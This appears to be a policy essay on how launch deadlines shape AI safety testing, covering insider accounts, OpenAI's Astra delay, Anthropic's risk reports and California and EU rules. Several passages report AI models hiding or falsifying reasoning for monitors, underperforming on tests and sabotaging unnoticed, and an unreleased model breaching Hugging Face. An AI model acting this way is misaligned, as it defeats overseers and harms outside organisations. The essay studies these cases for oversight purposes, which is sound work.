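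Neither case shows that the company skipped its tests. Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and needed three weeks to write up the results. Five days after launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and it said in the system card that it had already prepared the report. Late publication mainly harms outsiders, who lose the chance to object before the launch or to choose a different model. It would be evidence of rushed testing only if the tests had also finished late, and system cards seldom say when tests finished.

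Sometimes a later disclosure explains a gap. OpenAI confirmed in its postmortem that nobody had formally tested the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, and the Opus 4.6 card left out the model's January break-in because Anthropic had not yet discovered it. Most gaps have had no such disclosure. Companies could clear up many of them by publishing a list of every test they ran on a model, with dates, even if they kept sensitive results private.

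## What employees, former employees and practitioners report

Employees know things that companies leave out of their system cards, such as who asked for more time before a launch and what answer they got. Some have described these things to reporters, in court testimony, or in their own writing after leaving. How much they saw firsthand varies a lot. A person who ran the tests on a model knows how long they took, while a colleague on another team may know only that people were complaining.

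### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, because the company's leaders had set a launch date in May. The Post attributed this to three anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

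OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He thought that was enough time to complete them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again.

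Both sides agree on how long the tests took but disagree about whether that was enough. The team member also said that his colleagues held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

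This plan was sensible because a tester with bad news would not have to ask anyone to move the date, which probably made bad news easier to report. It could not help with a hazard that both versions shared, or one that takes longer than a week to find. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, so even if the testers had found something subtle, the group might not have had time to understand it before advising on the launch.

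The employees complained that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. They expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of those the Post quoted named a hazard that a longer testing period would have caught.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, made a stronger claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. They alleged that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved up the deadline for GPT-4o to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), which concerns another user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman chose 13 May because Google was due to present its Gemini model the next day, and that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

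If a court finds that all of this happened, it will have established that a rival's announcement led to a shortened test. So far these are allegations, and they add little independent evidence about the testing. The Carrier complaint relies on newspaper reports for the one-week figure and cites nobody who heard Altman overrule the safety staff. It also takes a tester's remarks from April 2025 about a later model, including the word "reckless", and applies them to GPT-4o. Both users had conversations about suicide with ChatGPT in 2025, after OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times, so longer tests in May 2024 would have examined a different version.

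### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described less thorough testing, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

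The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models on dangerous tasks, to learn how much harm a determined person could do with them, but it had done so only with older, weaker models. It also ran safety tests on *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

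OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published documents support parts of the newspaper's account. Within a week of the article, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and gave faster launches as a reason for relying on automated tests. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's dangerous capability testing, reviewed the company's public reports for *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* and found little evidence that it was testing specially trained versions as it had promised. Adler had left OpenAI by then, but anyone can check his claim against those reports. The newspaper's description of testers having only a few days cannot fit every tester, because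 METR had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* nevertheless cites METR's three weeks as support for the insiders.

The contrast between six months and a few days also makes the change look larger than it was. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, so its testers had to work out what to test. Later teams could rerun the tests they had built. Still, in the newspaper's report, as repeated in the Carrier complaint, someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. This is the closest testimony I know of to the slow hazard in the search model. Testers with only a week would have missed those capabilities the first time, although a team that knows about them can look for them in the next model straight away. On this evidence, short windows are most dangerous when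 a model can do something that no earlier model could.

Outside testers made similar complaints more recently in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The dates in system cards support this for some testers but show no steady decline overall. The dates also don't show how much testing was possible during the access period. Testers told the reporter that several groups often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

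Some tests are too expensive however much time the schedule allows. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments trade them, so a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

### Seven weeks to build Codex

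Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, admired the company's speed in an account he published three weeks after leaving (summarised in Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). A team of 17 built the coding assistant Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights and at weekends. French-Owen had never seen another organisation go from an idea to a free public product so fast.

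The Codex team had eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing staff, and a project manager. It had no safety specialist, but other staff could have done that work. OpenAI's *Codex system card* reports results from the company's standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In categories such as harassment, hate and personal data, Codex's model scored between 0.96 and 1, matching o3 or falling slightly below it. OpenAI ran these tests even though it did not expect people to use Codex for general conversation.

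A team in a hurry can easily run tests that already exist. It is unclear from Shibu's account of French-Owen's story whether anyone wanted a new test but had no time to build it. The story shows that a fast schedule can come from staff enthusiasm as well as from orders. People who are proud of the pace may be less likely to ask for a delay, and an outsider who interviewed them afterwards would hear no complaints about deadlines.

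### A model that may have skipped its review

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and several former insiders testified at the trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to launch without going through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026). Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

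Murati was senior enough to know what happened, and she would have risked a perjury charge by lying. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* notes that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the board to justify removing him, which makes a simple grudge less likely. But she now runs a competing company. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified at the same trial that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI responded to the whole case by saying that Musk wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company.

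If Murati's account is right, the pre-launch review process failed before anyone could look at a test result. The dispute was about whether the model needed a review at all. OpenAI makes the same kind of judgement when it decides whether an update counts as "frontier" and gets red teaming. Her testimony does not establish that a deadline was the reason for the failure, but a busy release schedule means people have to make this judgement more often and gives them a reason to decide against a review.

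### Warnings from before ChatGPT

OpenAI staff had seen people become attached to chatbots years before the flattering GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed several who had dealt with Replika, an app that let users create an artificial friend and ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some wrote that they needed them to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

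OpenAI staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the company's model. Some thought it was risky, and others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Adler, who led product safety at the time, described a related case in *Moral hazard*, an October 2025 essay in DT Next. A customer's role-playing game kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotic uses mainly because users became intensely attached, and it had no good way to manage the danger to people with mental health problems.

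So employees looked for this hazard, saw it and persuaded the company to act. Krueger later said some of the harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the 2021 rule governed what OpenAI's customers could build. When the company's own chatbot started behaving like a friend, nobody had turned the lessons from Replika into a required pre-launch test.

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to count how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By the time of the 2025 update, the product team was tracking how many users came back but still had no score for emotional reliance. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, says the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks returning users because their return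 shows that ChatGPT is useful. Even if that is true, a manager could see the number of returning users rise without a score for emotional reliance to weigh against it, which is the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about.

These witnesses were describing events from four or five years earlier, and people can easily misremember themselves as having been right. Their account is more reliable than most recollections because the arguments took place in writing, so OpenAI could use its own records to contradict them.

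Adler's view of the 2025 update is less direct, since he had left OpenAI late the previous year. He argues that the company could have tested for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also wonders what such a test would have shown. When he tested ChatGPT for sycophancy himself, he got results he called "extremely weird" in *Clear-Eyed AI*. Results like these can leave the people deciding on a launch unsure what to do, even when the test is cheap.

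### Leaving over priorities

Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control future, more powerful AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time. Altman replied on X that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

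Leike was senior enough to see how the company divided its attention, but he did not name any test that was skipped. Most people who lead a team also think it deserves more attention. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. But a departing co-founder may have reasons to be polite, so his statement does not fully offset Leike's.

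William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024. In a podcast interview that the Washington Post quoted, he said he had repeatedly seen safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because staff had to meet a product's launch date. He left three months before the GPT-4o launch, so the pattern he described must have begun with earlier products.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, testified at the Musk trial that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. It offered the members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the same work. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit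 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. That comparison with xAI does not contradict her account of how OpenAI had changed.

Adler has blamed competition between companies more than any one of them. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). That same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a new model, and Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward, a statement Adler quotes in his October essay. Altman's statement is unusually good evidence that a competitor can change a launch date, because he sets the dates. He did not say whether the testing for those releases started earlier too.

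### Who decides whether Meta reviews a product

Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), an NPR report based on internal documents given to reporters, describes how Meta reviews new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years, human reviewers had asked whether a feature might invade people's privacy, hurt minors or spread misleading content. The company now planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, product teams would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would assess the risks from their answers.

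Under Meta's old system, an update could not reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it. The Public's Radio reports in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that human review would no longer happen by default. Some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, would still be reviewed by a person, but the teams building the products would decide which.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, people would still handle complex cases, and products in the European Union would go through a separate process. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

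Automating routine reviews could give human reviewers more time for difficult ones, much as faster tests free time for slow hazards in the search model. But whether a project counts as routine depends on the questionnaire, and the people who fill it in have a deadline and are the least likely to recognise a danger outside their own field. If they don't mention a danger, the system can't assess it. These reviews cover features of social apps, so the documents provide little evidence about how Meta tests its language models.

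### Fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI described hazards that staff had already found. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which are hard to contain even in tests. They also said some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who know the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

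An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

All the sources on the internal debates are unnamed, and some of the people who discussed whether to continue training do not work at the companies. The sources are also few. Two dozen people would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 3,000 people OpenAI alone employed in mid-2025, so the article cannot show how many employees share the fear. The fear itself has better support. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

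In these accounts, the difficulty used to be noticing hazards and is now acting on them. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some dangers, but staff would still use the models every day, and the models would have no launch date and possibly no launch review.

### Ethics staff in companies built around launches

Interviews with staff can show researchers how ordinary work goes, while news reporting usually begins after something has gone wrong. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found three obstacles to this work. Staff struggled to make ethical questions a priority because launches came first. Companies set numerical goals, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent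 reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

As a result, raising a problem became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Suppose an ethics adviser finds a fault four days before a launch. The adviser cannot stop the launch and has no metric that shows the fault, and the one product manager who used to listen moved to another team last month. Whether anyone hears about the fault then depends on how much the adviser is willing to risk.

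The interviews predate the current pace of releases, and many companies have since written safety frameworks, but these mostly protect tests for severe risks. The older findings still seem to apply to other hazards, since the developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed also described evaluations that depend on business value. Campbell's account of dissolved teams closely fits the third obstacle.

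Interviews like these explain how a launch crowds out a concern, but not how often this happens. A week after each launch, a survey could ask everyone who tested the model which test they had most wanted to run but hadn't, and why. A longer testing window would help if most people answered "no time", but if most answered "nobody asked for it", the problem would lie with the roadmap.

### Who talks and who stays silent

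On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

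Whoever is right, a colleague with doubts about a launch now has a reason not to tell outsiders. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since more than two dozen people still talked to Mills within about six weeks. But they may change who speaks and lead more sources to stay anonymous and omit identifying details, which would leave fewer claims that anyone can check.

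Earlier confidentiality rules also limited what employees could say. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking AI companies to free staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. French-Owen was not allowed to tell people in detail what he was working on. Outside testers are also careful, because they depend on companies for access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios.

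People who speak to reporters are not a random sample. If 200 people help test a company's models and only ten think the time is too short, a persistent reporter can still find all ten. The accounts of the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times are therefore evidence that the complaint existed, but not that most testers shared it. Anonymity protects these people but also hides their motives, which might include a lost promotion or shares in a rival. Company spokespeople also have a motive, since their job is to defend the company.

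I trust insiders most on simple facts that a company could refute from its records, such as how many days a test took. OpenAI had good reason to deny the one-week figure for GPT-4o, but a member of its staff confirmed it. Whether a week was enough is a matter of opinion, and testers who wanted more time may overestimate what they would have found. Insiders are least reliable on why an executive chose a date, unless they were present for the decision or the executive gave the reason in public, as Altman did about DeepSeek.

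Most of this testimony also concerns OpenAI, where a boardroom crisis, several lawsuits and years of newspaper attention have given staff occasions to speak. Much less has come from people who test models at Google, xAI or the Chinese developers. Launches at those companies may be calmer, or the testers may have more to lose by talking.

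## When a hazard moved the date, and rules that separate checks from launches

Former OpenAI employees have described cases in which the company put launch dates ahead of testing. But in August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because of a hazard, and announced the slowdown while the model was still in development.

### The Astra delay

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the *Critical* level of hacking ability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. The worrying test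 results had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

At a lower level of the framework, *High*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it launches a model, while at Critical it must have them during development. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring Astra whenever it worked as an agent. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

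By then, OpenAI had probably already paused some training for another reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to launch. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense, so a full two-week pause must have begun by about 4 August, and an outside timeline that put it between 14 and 28 August is probably wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face breach in July. The company used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

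OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so the released model had probably finished training more than a few days before it went on sale.

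### New checks inside the company

In the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before they should pause the work. OpenAI thus puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike NASA's managers during *Columbia*'s last flight.

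OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the model runs it monitors. This is much less than a fifth of all the company's computing, but OpenAI has to supply it whether or not a launch is near.

OpenAI also added a check that is independent of customer launches. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an Astra model must pass blocking alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before most OpenAI staff can use it as a coding agent. A check at this point might catch a model that ignores restrictions while it still has access to little of the company's software.

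### Which hazards stopped the clock

OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before Astra existed, and its tests could produce a worrying result within days. Under its framework, expert hacking ability was already serious enough to delay a model, so nobody had to persuade the company's leaders of that.

No such threshold applied to the Hugging Face breach. Hacking ability was a tracked category, but the framework did not specify how to respond to the warning signs that staff saw weeks earlier, and OpenAI paused training only after the breach. In this one summer, of these two hazards, only the one with a threshold slowed work before it had done any known harm.

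It is unclear how much of the delay each hazard caused. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune). Two weeks later, a spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

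Another hazard did not delay the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These abilities weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI had just spent weeks extending. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously but launched anyway. Deliberate underperformance was only a research category in the 2025 framework, so no test result in that category could automatically stop a launch.

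OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. Most of these results came from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke fewer security rules than its predecessor. Companies also tend to set thresholds for the hazards they consider most severe, so severity may explain why hacking delayed Astra and weaker monitoring did not. A company is more likely to announce a delay that follows a published rule, so the public might never know if a bad result on sycophancy moved a launch by two weeks.

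### A delay that the calendar does not show

OpenAI released Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT. That is the median gap between its main models, so someone who knew only the release dates would not notice a delay. OpenAI has not published the original date, and its spokesperson told Forlini only that the delay lasted "a certain number of weeks". If it lasted three or four weeks, OpenAI had planned to launch Astra 28 to 35 days after Sol, which would have been one of its shortest gaps.

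Moving a launch date to deal with one hazard does not necessarily give testers more time to look for others. OpenAI spent more of the extra weeks on some hazards than on others. It reported a large improvement in resistance to hacking requests. In tests that used tricks to get past the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The improvement came partly from new training methods, not only from the delay. The system card's change log shows that six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its explanation of why good alignment results did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting. Nineteen days after launch, it corrected results from a misconfigured health test.

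OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to wait. Its models had just attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay is good evidence that a hazard can delay a flagship model, but weaker evidence that a tester's doubts could delay a routine update.

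The closest parallels are at Anthropic. In June, it released a safer version of Mythos, its best model at hacking, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". This changed which model customers could get, but it is unclear whether it also changed the release date. During its freeze that spring, Anthropic checked the tasks its models trained on, but no launch date is known to have moved as a result. A week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report.

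### Reports that follow the calendar

That risk report came from a rule Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company must publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has just launched anything. The report covers every model that customers can use, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

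Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next risk report, when it launches a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, a decision it may make some time after staff begin using the model. Each risk report must review any decisions to use such models internally since the previous report.

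The reports go further than system cards because they assess the company's overall level of risk and explain why it thinks continuing is justified, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. But their required list of hazards is short:

- chemical and biological weapons;
- misaligned AI in settings where it could do great damage;
- AI that automates research, especially AI research.

The policy has no specific threshold for criminal hacking, so the hazard that delayed Astra would not have triggered the same response at Anthropic. The company covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The policy also doesn't cover flattery or emotional dependence, although Anthropic says it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects.

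Anthropic's main models have recently come out a median of 45 days apart, so two to four would launch between reports. The report of 14 August covered models only up to 15 July, so it missed Opus 5, which went on sale on 24 July. A periodic report is therefore a poor substitute for testing a new model, but it is better suited to hazards that build up across models, such as AI speeding up the company's own research.

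### What METR found in the August report

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version, which was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe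 from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published a separate assessment of the speed-up on the same day, after 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters under the policy because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any report from which it has removed important evidence.

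Anthropic had looked for this hazard and seen it, and the version its leaders had included the uncertainty. The failure was in the public account, which METR's review corrected 83 days after the report came out. By then, Anthropic had launched two more main models. Readers still can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

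A launch review would probably have missed this hazard, because such reviews usually assess whether one model is safe to sell. If six successive models each speed up research a little, all six might pass while the company's ability to check its own work falls behind.

### When the legal duties begin

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new or substantially changed frontier model by the time they release it. Some of the law's duties don't depend on a release. A developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death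 or serious injury.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Emotional dependence could affect a million people and still fall outside this definition, because it harms them separately and slowly.

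In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes a set amount of computing power, or after the developer learns that it will. This duty can begin before there is a finished model to test. Other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, begin only once the model is on the market. The Next Web pointed out that these duties may therefore not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

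Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to run lighter tests at set points in development, such as after a certain period or amount of computing, and a full assessment before launch. They must consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks to society, a step that most companies' own frameworks barely commit them to.

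These legal lists have already changed what companies write down. OpenAI's 2026 governance document and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework both cover harmful manipulation, while neither company's main voluntary policy has a threshold for it. However, the EU code mainly covers attempts to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it applies poorly to a chatbot that flatters lonely users one at a time.

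| Rule | When the duty begins | Hazards it brings into view | Hazards it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, Critical level | During development, once a model may have reached the level | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research | Slow or reversible harm; hazards without a test |
| OpenAI's new alignment check | Before wider internal use | Ignoring restrictions, unauthorised actions | Gradual harm to customers |
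| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months; sooner for much riskier models | Weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Hacking by criminals, flattery, emotional dependence |
| SB 53 | At launch for model reports; every three months for internal use; after an incident | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Harm spread over many small cases |
| EU act and code | During training for notification; during development for lighter tests; before launch for a full assessment | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, mass manipulation | Research models that never go on sale |

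California might soon require risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use, under a bill called SB 1119. Lehane (2026) reported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the bill was on its way to the governor in September with OpenAI's support. A law based on who uses a product may also catch hazards that fall short of a catastrophe.

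### A calendar is also a deadline

A fixed reporting date can cause the same hurry as a launch date. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra days had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hasty attempts to find out what a model can do. FDA reviewers had faced a similar problem when approvals bunched just before their target dates.

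The current policy gives Anthropic a three-month window to publish a report, so staff can delay it to repeat a doubtful test without breaking the rule. The work can still become routine. A team that has to update a 186-page document twice a year may copy most of it from the previous version, particularly if nobody outside reads it closely.

The reports have had substance so far. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the gap lasted until the report's cut-off date, Anthropic launched five main models during it. Anthropic also published its February risk report during the gap, so periodic reports do not guarantee that such gaps are found promptly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi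 writes that he had been sceptical about the reports but changed his mind because this one revealed so much that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

Outside review may keep the reports from becoming routine. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Staff have less reason to reuse an old argument when they know someone will check it line by line. But Anthropic must get an outside review only in some circumstances, and it helps choose the reviewers.

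### Gates that push models indoors

If a company has to pass more checks to sell a model, it may decide to use the model internally and sell something weaker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, the August report described an unreleased Anthropic model more capable than Mythos 5. Checks may not be why Anthropic hadn't released it, since a company always has models that are unfinished or would cost too much to offer widely. Still, the public would learn little about such a model from launch rules alone, even if it did much of the company's research.

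Developers can also put checks on internal use, as OpenAI did with Astra and as Anthropic's 30-day rule partly does. Both checks have weak points. OpenAI's alignment gate comes before *wider* internal use, so some staff will already have used the model, and Anthropic's rule depends on its own judgement that a model is significantly riskier. Lehane proposes a duty that would be harder to avoid and would apply even to models a company never meant to sell. It would apply when a model, during development or testing, gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and either gains material access to protected systems or confidential information, or alters or destroys them. The developer would then have to notify that organisation promptly, even if the model did no damage.

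### What waiting costs

A delay keeps useful features from customers, and strict safeguards can do the same after launch. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic's models had already refused to help Hugging Face against the July attack, so the company turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini reports. Each day that defenders can't use a capable model, they lose some chance to find flaws before criminals do.

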